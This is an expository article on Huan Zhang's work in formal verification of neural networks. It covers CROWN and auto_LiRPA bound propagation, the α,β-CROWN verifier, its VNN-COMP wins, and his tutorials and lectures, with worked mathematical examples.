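# Huan Zhang's tutorials, tools and community work in neural network verification

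## Linear bound propagation and the auto_LiRPA library, 2018 to 2020

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified for every input in a given set, or finding an input for which it does not. Machine learning models are usually judged by test scores, but verification uses the standard of proof from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops verification algorithms and the software that runs them. Most of this work builds on CROWN, a method he and Tsui-Wei Weng published with three co-authors in 2018. Open-source tools based on CROWN have won the field's annual competition every year since 2021.

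Zhang completed his PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 under Cho-Jui Hsieh and was a postdoctoral researcher with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University from 2021 to 2023, according to his home page, *Huan Zhang*. He became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in August 2023, according to the university's page *Huan Zhang*. He worked on CROWN during his PhD, while interning at IBM Research.

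### The verification problem

A classifier for handwritten digits might take an image of 784 grey pixels, compute a score for each of the ten digits, and label the image with the highest-scoring digit. If it correctly labels an image as a 7, it should still do so when the pixels get slightly lighter or darker, each by at most ε. The images within that limit form a box around the original, with one dimension per pixel, and the score for 7 must stay above the other nine everywhere in the box. The box and this requirement together make up a specification. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call the box the precondition and the requirement the postcondition in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a monograph that Zhang co-wrote.

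In practice a verifier works with margins, the differences between the true class's score and each other class's score. One extra layer of weights can do the subtraction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, look for the smallest value of each margin over the box. If all nine minima are positive, the network assigns the true class to every image in the box.

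Ordinary networks often fail this requirement. In the lecture slides *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Zhang (2021) gives the example of a classifier that mistook an image of a bagel for a grand piano after a change too small to see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

Testing cannot rule them out. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to try, a number with 237 digits. An attack searches more efficiently. The standard one, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and moves them back whenever they leave the box. Finding a misclassified image proves that the network fails the specification, but finding none doesn't prove that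 it passes, because the error has many local peaks over the box and the search may have stopped on a low one. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst error in the box, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. In practice, many published defences withstood the attacks of their day but failed against later, stronger ones.

An exact answer is possible in principle. The most common nonlinearity in these networks is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to minimise. But a ReLU whose input can take either sign within the box is an unstable neuron, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations of signs. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time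 polynomial in the size of the network. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest label-changing perturbation, where n is the number of neurons and the size of a perturbation is the sum of its pixel changes.

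A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every problem in its scope given enough time. CROWN is sound but gives up completeness for speed. It computes a lower bound on the true minimum of the margin. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the bound may just be loose.

Interval arithmetic, which researchers in the field call interval bound propagation, is the sound method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer, and takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Its weakness is that it treats neurons as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same pixels.

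Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds even for a very small network. Let g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives g ≥ 0 − 1 = −1. The true minimum of g is 0. No x attains −1, because the first ReLU is 0 only at x = −1 and the second is 1 only at x = 1.

### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) tracks that dependence by passing linear functions through the network instead of numbers. The method has three steps.

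CROWN first encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the ReLU's input z is known to lie in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so a single line is exact in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. The upper line then joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its formula is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is az, where any slope a from 0 to 1 keeps it below the ReLU. CROWN takes a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

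The second step works backward from the output, a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, to find a linear function that never exceeds it. CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line, since subtracting something larger leaves something smaller. This gives a linear expression in the inputs of those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLUs. Multiplying out gives those earlier ReLUs new weights, whose signs determine the next substitutions, and the process repeats layer by layer until the expression depends only on the pixels.

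The result is an inequality, f(x) ≥ A·x + b, that holds for every x in the input set. The third step minimises the right-hand side, which is easy because it is linear. Over a box of half-width ε around an image x₀, the minimum is A·x₀ + b − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …). Similar formulas apply when the input set limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes or their Euclidean norm.

For g on [−1, 1], the input of the first ReLU lies in [0, 2], so it is stable and equals x + 1. The second is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, and its upper line is (x + 1)/2. Its weight in g is −1, so the upper line is the one to use:

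g(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5x + 0.5 ≥ 0.

This is the true minimum. The two occurrences of x partly cancel, which is exactly what interval arithmetic could not take into account.

The bound is looser when x ranges over [−2, 2], which makes both ReLUs unstable. The true minimum is still 0, but CROWN gives g ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 1) = 0.5x, and therefore g ≥ −1. Interval arithmetic gives −2. The least-area rule picks a slope of 1 for the first ReLU's lower line, but a slope of 0.5 would have given −0.5. The rule is a sensible default, but choosing a different slope can tighten the bound.

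In a deep network, CROWN computes l and u with the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output, from the first layer onward. This repetition takes up most of the computing time, which grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. That growth is polynomial, but the method is too slow for repeated use on large networks.

The backward pass works for any nonlinearity, not only the ReLU, that can be bounded above and below by lines on [l, u]. For the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords, since each curve is convex left of zero and concave right of it. The title's "general activation functions" refers to this generality, which was the main novelty in 2018 because the earlier fast methods that gave useful bounds on multi-layer networks handled only ReLUs.

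The closest of those was Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and their co-authors had published a few months before. It uses the same upper line but makes the lower line parallel to it, with slope u/(u − l). On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact answer, Fast-Lin certified perturbations two to three times smaller than the true limit, but ran more than 10,000 times faster. CROWN contains Fast-Lin as a special case, and its adaptive slope let it certify moderately larger perturbations. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average certified change per pixel rose by 26 per cent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. On a four-layer digit network it rose by 21 per cent, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. Computing time roughly doubled, to about 17 seconds an image for the CIFAR-10 network and 4 seconds for the digit network, on one processor core. For a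 network of more than 10,000 neurons it was about a minute.

These are averages, and the adaptive slope can sometimes give a looser bound. On g over [−2, 2], Fast-Lin's lower bound is −0.75, better than CROWN's −1. CROWN produced proofs quickly for networks far larger than Reluplex could handle, but the proofs covered only tiny changes to each image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.00169 is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

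Other researchers were developing similar methods. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had used linear programming theory to derive bounds equivalent to Fast-Lin's. At ETH Zurich, Gagandeep Singh and three colleagues built DeepPoly, which they presented in January 2019, two months after the CROWN paper appeared online. They based it on abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing programs by tracking sets of possible values. DeepPoly uses the same upper line for the ReLU as CROWN. Its lower line has slope 0 or 1, whichever encloses less area, and its "backsubstitution" is the same as CROWN's backward pass. The auto_LiRPA documentation, from Zhang's own group, lists CROWN and DeepPoly as a single algorithm, "CROWN/DeepPoly".

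DeepPoly did add one thing, an analysis designed to stay sound when computers round their arithmetic. Rounding can make a bound that is correct on paper slightly wrong in a program, and Singh and colleagues noted that Fast-Lin and Reluplex were not sound under rounding.

### From verification to training

Bounds that are fast enough to compute can also be used to train the network. CROWN-IBP, introduced in a 2019 paper by Zhang, Chen and co-authors, computes l and u for the hidden layers with fast interval bounds, runs CROWN's backward pass only from the output, and trains the network to strengthen the resulting guarantee. It reduced the verified error, the share of test images for which the bounds fail to prove the correct label, to 7.02 per cent for digits at ε = 0.3 and 66.94 per cent for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

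### auto_LiRPA

All of this assumed a plain network in which each layer feeds only the next. Modern architectures have connections that skip layers, branches that merge again, and products of two computed quantities. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers extended linear bounds to residual networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, but each time they derived the formulas from scratch and wrote code that worked for only one architecture. In his 2021 slides, Zhang called CROWN hard to understand, derive and implement. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compare this to the days before automatic differentiation, when researchers derived training gradients by hand.

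The auto_LiRPA library computes bounds in much the same way that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, computes gradients. PyTorch represents a network as a computational graph, whose nodes are inputs, weights and elementary operations and whose arrows show which results feed which operations. To compute gradients, it needs only a local rule for each kind of operation and a general procedure for traversing the graph. In auto_LiRPA, the local rule takes a linear bound written in terms of an operation's result and rewrites it in terms of the operation's inputs. For a ReLU, the rule is the choice between the two lines. For a matrix multiplication by fixed weights, the rule is exact. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, and Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and Zhang contributed equally to the paper.

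The walk starts at the output with a coefficient of 1 and moves backward. At each node the algorithm applies the local rule, passes the resulting coefficients to the nodes that feed it, and sets the node's own coefficient to zero. A node can feed several later ones, so the algorithm keeps a count for each node and processes it only after adding up the contributions from all its successors. In the small function g, for example, x enters twice. The branch through ReLU(x + 1) sends back a coefficient of 1 and the branch through ReLU(x) sends back −0.5, which add up to the 0.5 in the bound above. Skip connections in deep image classifiers are handled the same way. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any acyclic graph whose local rules are all sound, only input nodes have non-zero coefficients when the walk ends, and the linear bounds are valid.

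The library also has a forward mode, which expresses each node's bounds directly in terms of the inputs as it moves through the graph. Its hybrid modes get l and u for the hidden nodes from a method that needs less computation, and use backward propagation only for the output. One of these is CROWN-IBP, generalised to arbitrary graphs.

Users don't see most of this. They define a PyTorch model in the usual way, describe the permitted changes to the input, and call a function named compute_bounds. The auto_LiRPA quick-start guide compares this to obtaining gradients and demonstrates it on an 18-layer image classifier. A new architecture needs new mathematics only if it contains an operation for which the library has no rule. For this reason, other research groups later built tools on auto_LiRPA.

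This generality also allowed more kinds of input sets. Weights are nodes in the graph just as pixels are, so the same method can bound the effect of changing them. Xu and colleagues used this to train a small network whose error provably stays low when its weights change slightly. The network tended to do better on unseen data, though they could not rule out a side effect of the training as the cause. For text, they allowed up to six words in a sentence to be replaced by synonyms and found the worst combination with dynamic programming, which works word by word instead of listing every combination.

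The text experiments most clearly extended what was possible, because nobody had trained a Transformer with guarantees of this kind before. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A Transformer with ordinary training classified 82.0 per cent of test sentences correctly. Interval bounds could prove it robust to a single substitution for only 0.6 per cent of sentences, while forward and backward linear bounds together proved it for 65.0 per cent, and for 38.7 per cent with six substitutions. Training with the bounds raised the proved share at six substitutions to 77.4 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy to 78.5 per cent. Interval bounds alone reached 76.6 per cent in that setting, so the tighter method made the most difference on the network without special training.

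For images, the obstacle was the number of classes, because CROWN-IBP computes a separate margin bound for each rival class. This is practical for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. Xu, Shi and Zhang's team noticed that training needs only one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. They therefore made the loss the output node of the graph and bounded it directly. This "loss fusion" removes the dependence on the number of classes, and training with it took about three to five times as long as ordinary training.

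The resulting numbers are a mixed lot:

| Dataset and permitted change per pixel | Ordinary test error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels (1,000 classes), 1/255 | 83.77% | 91.27% |

The CIFAR-10 figure was the best published at the time, but it improved on CROWN-IBP by only a third of a percentage point. The paper was also the first to train with linear bounds on the two larger datasets. Even so, the best ImageNet model had guarantees for fewer than one in eleven test images, and it misclassified most unaltered images. The paper did more to widen the range of networks for which guarantees could be computed than to strengthen the guarantees themselves.

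In his 2021 slides, Zhang listed the remaining problems. Networks trained for provable robustness were much less accurate than ordinary ones, and the training did not scale to large modern classifiers such as the 50-layer ResNet-50. An alternative was to train a network against attacks, which reduces accuracy less, and verify it afterwards, but a single pass of CROWN on such a network usually gave bounds too loose to prove anything. The looseness comes from the unstable neurons, as it did for g on [−2, 2]. Branch and bound removes it by splitting these neurons into cases and bounding each case separately.

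## The α,β-CROWN verifier and its first competition wins, 2021 to 2023

CROWN's rule for choosing lower lines can pick a poor slope, but its bounds can be loose even at the best slope. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much of this looseness a better choice of lines could remove, and found that it was very little. Zhang was one of the five authors, and the methods he worked on next had to tighten the bounds in another way.

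### The convex relaxation barrier

The smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle. Its top edge is CROWN's upper line, and its two lower edges are the lines 0 and z. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers can do this exactly. For the same l and u, CROWN's bound can never be tighter than the linear program's, because CROWN keeps only one lower line per neuron. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to a family of fast methods, including Wong and Kolter's.

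The earlier example g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−2, 2] shows this limit. At x = −1 both ReLUs are 0, but the triangle allows ReLU(x) to be as large as 0.5. The true minimum of g is therefore 0, while the linear program gives only g ≥ −0.5, the same bound CROWN gives with its best slope.

To see how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for a range of digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The linear programs certified only slightly larger perturbations than Wong and Kolter's much faster bound. The smallest perturbations that an attack found were 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the linear programs certified. A weak attack could account for part of that gap, but the relaxation also fell well short of the true answer where an exact solver computed it.

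The barrier applies to methods that relax each nonlinearity separately. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past it by relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Zhang and his collaborators kept the simple linear bounds, tightened them as far as possible, and then split the problem into cases.

### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

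Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x on [−1, 1]. It equals 0.5x when x is positive and −0.5x when x is negative, so its minimum is 0. The ReLU has a positive weight, so CROWN replaces it with a lower line αx:

f(x) ≥ αx − 0.5x = (α − 0.5)x ≥ −|α − 0.5|.

Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −0.5, and CROWN's least-area rule uses a slope of 1 here. At α = 0.5 the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum.

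A real network can have thousands of these slopes. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tune them all together by gradient ascent, a procedure called α-CROWN in later papers. Because auto_LiRPA computes its bounds with ordinary PyTorch operations, PyTorch can compute how the bound changes with each slope. In the example, the gradient at the starting point α = 1 is −1, so the procedure lowers α towards 0.5. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the procedure stops early, the bound is looser but still sound.

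With l and u held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. The procedure can do better because the l and u of deeper neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so gradient ascent tightens them too. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. The procedure still doesn't break the barrier, since a new linear program that Xu and colleagues built from the tightened l and u gave a slightly better bound than the procedure did.

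### Branch and bound on a GPU

Splitting can remove the remaining gap. A branch-and-bound verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any it can prove, and splits the rest again until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

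Splitting ReLU(x) once is enough to prove g ≥ 0 on [−2, 2]. If x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) equals x, and replacing ReLU(x + 1) with its lower bound x + 1 gives g ≥ (x + 1) − x = 1. If x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) equals 0, so g = ReLU(x + 1) ≥ 0.

Branch and bound was already the standard framework for exact verification, but most verifiers solved a linear program for every case. A GPU is fast when it can apply the same arithmetic to many sets of numbers at once, and linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise in this way. CROWN uses the same sequence of matrix multiplications for each case, with different values of l, u and the slopes, so the verifier can stack hundreds of cases into one batch. Xu and colleagues processed batches of 200 to 400 cases, and on three CIFAR-10 networks their verifier was roughly 4 to 20 times faster than the best one based on linear programs.

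A rival GPU verifier, based on a technique called Lagrangian decomposition, came closer to the new verifier's speed. It took 230 seconds on average for the deepest network, against 82 for the new verifier. On the hardest problems for the smallest network, the two took about the same time, at 628 and 634 seconds. Much of the gain over linear programming evidently came from moving the work to a GPU, which another method could also do.

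Xu and colleagues also proved that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete, because CROWN doesn't check whether any input satisfies all of a case's constraints. Suppose the verifier splits g's other neuron first, and then ReLU(x). One of the resulting cases requires both x + 1 ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, which no x satisfies. CROWN still sets the first ReLU to 0 and the second to x, and computes a lower bound of −2 for g = −x over the whole interval. This bound doesn't prove the property, and there are no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues therefore kept a linear-programming solver in reserve to detect empty cases.

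### β-CROWN: using the split constraints

Ignoring the constraints also weakens the bounds on non-empty cases. In the case x ≥ 0, f is 0.5x, but CROWN still minimises over [−1, 1] and gets −0.5 at x = −1, which is outside the case. With one variable, the interval could be shortened to [0, 1]. But the boundary where a hidden neuron changes sign usually crosses the input box at an angle, and CROWN's formula for the minimum requires the whole box.

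Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the constraint into the function. If x ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, then βx is never negative, and subtracting it can only make the function smaller:

f(x) = 0.5x ≥ 0.5x − βx = (0.5 − β)x.

The right-hand side is a valid lower bound for this case, and its minimum over the full interval is −|0.5 − β|. Choosing β = 0.5 gives 0.

In the other case, x ≤ 0, f is −0.5x, and plain CROWN again gives −0.5, this time from x = 1. Now βx is never positive, so the method adds it:

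f(x) = −0.5x ≥ −0.5x + βx = (β − 0.5)x.

Again β = 0.5 gives 0. Both cases are at least 0, which proves f ≥ 0 on the whole interval.

β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for moving a constraint into the quantity being minimised. A network has one for each split neuron. When CROWN's backward pass reaches that neuron, it adds or subtracts β from the neuron's coefficient and carries on as before, so the cost of a pass grows at the same rate as CROWN's. Gradient ascent then tunes the α and β values together. With l and u fixed, the best values match a linear program that includes the split constraints, and tightening l and u as well usually gives something better.

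The multipliers also expose empty cases. For the impossible case of g, with one multiplier per constraint, the bound is

−x + β₁(x + 1) − β₂x = (β₁ − β₂ − 1)x + β₁.

Setting β₂ = β₁ − 1 removes x and leaves β₁, which can be as large as we like. Because the lower bound can grow without limit, the case contains no points, and the verifier can discard it without a linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

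### Speed and verified accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the share of properties that timed out.

| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear programs) | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
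| Fast and Complete (α-CROWN) | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB (Lagrangian decomposition on a GPU) | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

By these averages, β-CROWN was 20 to 480 times faster than BaBSR and about two to three times faster than BaDNB, the closest competitor. Most of the times for the other tools came from their own authors, so the hardware may have differed. Some of β-CROWN's speed also came from using BaDNB's better rule for choosing which neuron to split. With BaBSR's older rule, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on the Base network instead of 118.

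Most of the remaining difference between β-CROWN and BaBSR comes from the number of branches each examined. On the Base network, β-CROWN examined an average of 208,000 branches per property, or about 1,760 a second, while BaBSR examined about 1,000 in total, fewer than one every two seconds.

A complete verifier can also stop early and report what it has proved so far. Wang and colleagues used this to measure verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. They compared β-CROWN with two methods that get past the convex relaxation barrier. PRIMA relaxes several neurons together, and SDP-FO uses semidefinite programming, a tighter but much more expensive kind of relaxation. Three of their seven networks give the range:

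| Network and permitted change per pixel | CROWN/DeepPoly | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv, 0.3 | 1.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix, 2/255 | 23.5% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 53.0% |

The most striking result was on the digit network, which its developers had trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify. A single CROWN pass proved only 1 per cent of images. Branch and bound raised that to 70.5 per cent in about 21 seconds an image, whereas SDP-FO needed more than 20 hours. β-CROWN had the highest verified accuracy on all seven networks, though sometimes by only a point or two. On CNN-B-Adv, 18.5 per cent of the images had neither a proof nor a successful attack.

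Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each individual case is still subject to the barrier. β-CROWN outperformed the tighter relaxations because it could bound a very large number of cases quickly. Wang and colleagues also wrote that all branch-and-bound verifiers, including theirs, were confined to fairly small models, far from ImageNet scale. β-CROWN also could not guarantee completeness for nonlinearities such as the sigmoid, which splitting does not make linear.

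### GCP-CROWN: adding cutting planes

In 2022 the group added cutting planes, which tighten the relaxation itself. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that always holds in the real network but excludes part of the relaxed region. It can involve several neurons, so it can capture relationships between them that are lost when each neuron is relaxed with a separate triangle. For g, one such inequality is ReLU(x + 1) ≥ ReLU(x), which is true because x + 1 is always greater than x. Adding it raises the linear program's bound from −0.5 to 0 without any splitting. This example is too easy because the inequality is the very property to be proved, but useful cuts in a real network also relate neurons to one another.

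GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation use inequalities called general cutting planes (GCP). In its 2022 competition entry, the team described the method as the most general form of linear bound propagation for verification at that time.

### The team

The α,β-CROWN verifier combines these methods with auto_LiRPA. For small networks, it can also use a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles the on-or-off choice at each ReLU exactly. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists Zhang, Kaidi Xu of Northeastern University and Shiqi Wang of Columbia University as equal contributors to the first competition entry. Xu and Zhang had co-led α-CROWN, and all three had co-led β-CROWN. The team also included Zhouxing Shi, who had co-led auto_LiRPA, and Yihan Wang, a co-author of the α-CROWN paper, both at UCLA. The senior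 members were Xue Lin at Northeastern, Suman Jana at Columbia, Cho-Jui Hsieh at UCLA and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon.

Zhang was still a postdoctoral researcher, and the younger members were his collaborators rather than his students. By the 2022 competition, Xu had moved to Drexel University, while Wang was still at Columbia. Shi was still at UCLA in 2023, when he was first author of the work that extended the verifier's branch and bound to general nonlinearities. Zhang, who was moving to Illinois, led the 2023 team with Linyi Li, also of Illinois.

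### How VNN-COMP works

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, was a friendly comparison in which teams ran their own tools and reported the results. From 2021, the organisers ran every tool on Amazon's cloud service. Teams could choose machines with stronger processors or machines with GPUs, and both types cost the same, about three dollars an hour in 2022.

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks use ONNX, a common file format for trained models. The specifications use VNN-LIB, a format that describes a counterexample to the property, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. Related problems form a benchmark, whose time limits can total at most six hours.

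A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points. In 2021, however, a counterexample earned only 1 point if random tests or a simple attack could also find one. Tools lost 100 points for each wrong answer in 2021 and 2022, and 150 in 2023. The organisers gave small bonuses to the fastest tools in 2021 and 2022 but not in 2023. To get each tool's total, they rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, then added up the tool's rescaled scores. This gave a benchmark with 20 problems the same weight as one with 200.

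The correct answer to a verification problem is often unknown in advance, so in 2021 the organisers settled disagreements by comparing the tools' answers, though they conceded that a tool that disagreed with the rest might be right. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a better rule that requires a tool claiming a violation to supply the offending input, which the organisers can check by running the network.

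### Results from 2021 to 2023

α,β-CROWN won all three competitions:

| Year | Teams | α,β-CROWN | Runner-up | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 779.7 | VeriNet, 705.0 | 800 |
| 2022 | 11 | 1274.9 | MN-BaB, 1017.5 | 1300 |
| 2023 | 7 | 930.9 | Marabou, 594.1 | 1000 |

The 2021 organisers calculated scores using two methods of subtracting start-up time. The other method produced the same top two, with scores of 779.2 and 701.2. VeriNet came from Imperial College London, MN-BaB from ETH Zurich, and Marabou from a team at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

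α,β-CROWN led in 2022 because it proved more properties, 723 against 585 for MN-BaB and 526 for VeriNet. The three tools found almost the same number of counterexamples, 227, 227 and 228 respectively. All three combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. In 2021, the OVAL team from Oxford, which shared third place, had already used β-CROWN as one of its bounding methods.

α,β-CROWN did not lead on every benchmark. The VNN-COMP 2021 award certificate lists five category wins for it, out of eight scored benchmarks. In 2023 it came fifth of six on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where one penalty reduced a near-perfect result to 91.4 points. nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University that ran without a GPU, won that benchmark. FastBATLLNN, which handles only one special type of network, tied with α,β-CROWN on that type.

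On a 2023 benchmark about electrical power systems, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score, solving 19 problems and receiving the full 100 points. A tool's total score therefore depends on accepting many kinds of network as well as on solving hard problems, and auto_LiRPA's generality was an advantage here.

Entrants also proposed benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 2021 benchmark of residual networks and won it. Several organisers entered tools, and Christopher Brix, first author of the 2023 report, was on that year's α,β-CROWN team. The organisers published the problems, detailed results and scoring scripts, so outsiders could check the scores.

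α,β-CROWN's winning margin in 2023 should have been larger. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that Marabou received 100 points for claiming proofs for all 200 problems on a set of small vision Transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 79 and received 39.5 points. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results on this benchmark were unsound, because an external solver it relied on could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Without those 100 points, Marabou would have come fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

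## Tutorials, lectures and workshops, 2020 to 2026

While entering competitions, the developers of α,β-CROWN also taught its methods to researchers in other fields. auto_LiRPA let those researchers compute bounds without deriving them, but they still had to learn what the bounds meant and how to state a property worth proving.

### The AAAI 2022 tutorial

On 23 February 2022, Zhang, Kaidi Xu, Shiqi Wang and Cho-Jui Hsieh presented "Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks: Theory and Practice" at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). All four had been on the team that won VNN-COMP in 2021. According to the conference timetable, AAAI's *Tutorials* (2022), their tutorial was scheduled for an hour and three-quarters, and many others for four hours.

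According to the abstract published by AAAI (2023), the theory part covered the mathematical formulation of the verification problem and an introduction to bound propagation. The practical part was a coding session with auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. The presenters supplied complete examples for image classifiers and sequence models so that participants could later verify their own networks. AAAI's page links to a separate website for the materials.

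This is Zhang's only documented tutorial at a major machine-learning conference. As of April 2025, his home page listed no others. Others have since taught similar material. A half-day lab at AAAI 2026 introduced VNN-COMP and its file formats. NNV's *Conference Tutorials* lists two contributors to the NNV verifier, Taylor Johnson and Ben Wooding, among the lab's organisers.

### The VALSE webinar

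In June 2021, eight months before the AAAI tutorial, Zhang covered much of the same material in a webinar for VALSE, a Chinese seminar series on computer vision and machine learning. His slides explain the subject to newcomers in English, with the key terms also in Chinese.

He drew three nested boxes around an image. The middle box marks the classifier's true robustness, the largest range of changes that never alters the label. A successful attack gives the outer box, because the true limit must lie inside it. A verifier gives the inner box, where it has proved that the label cannot change. Stronger attacks and verifiers bring the outer and inner boxes closer to the middle one.

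Accuracy under attack and verified accuracy can be close, as Zhang's results for a digit classifier with certified training show. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, the classifier was right on 93.95 per cent of images under a projected gradient descent attack, and the verifier proved 92.98 per cent robust to any such change. The true robust accuracy therefore lay between these figures, which are about one percentage point apart. With changes of up to 0.4, the figures were 90.53 and 87.94 per cent, a gap of about 2.6 points.

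Zhang compared CROWN to the gradient for an audience that already trained networks. Both are computed backward through the network, and when the input box shrinks to a single point, the slope of CROWN's linear bound is the gradient. For example, the ReLU in f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x is stable near x = 1, so the bound is 0.5x, and its slope of 0.5 is also the derivative of f.

He also gave rough running times for three approaches to verification. Exact mixed-integer programming took hours, linear programming took minutes, and bound propagation took seconds, with each method about 100 times faster than the one before it.

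One slide contains a mistake that could confuse a beginner. For a lower bound, it pairs positive weights with the ReLU's upper line and negative weights with the lower line, which is the wrong way round.

The slides link to an online notebook where viewers could run auto_LiRPA. The auto_LiRPA documentation has a similar exercise, a short script that bounds the outputs of a small image classifier with four methods, from interval arithmetic to α-CROWN.

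### Guest lectures

Zhang also gave guest lectures in four university courses. The titles and terms below come from his home page.

| Term | Course | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | Deep Learning and Assured Autonomy Analysis, Nebraska | CROWN: A Linear Relaxation Framework for Neural Network Verification |
| Spring 2021 | Hybrid Systems, Stony Brook | Complete and Incomplete Neural Network Verification with Efficient Bound Propagations |
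| Spring 2022 | Advanced Topics in Security, Privacy and Machine Learning, Illinois | Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks: Challenges and Recent Advances |
| Spring 2023 | Trustworthy Machine Learning, Yale | Formal Verification and Adversarial Attacks of Neural Networks |

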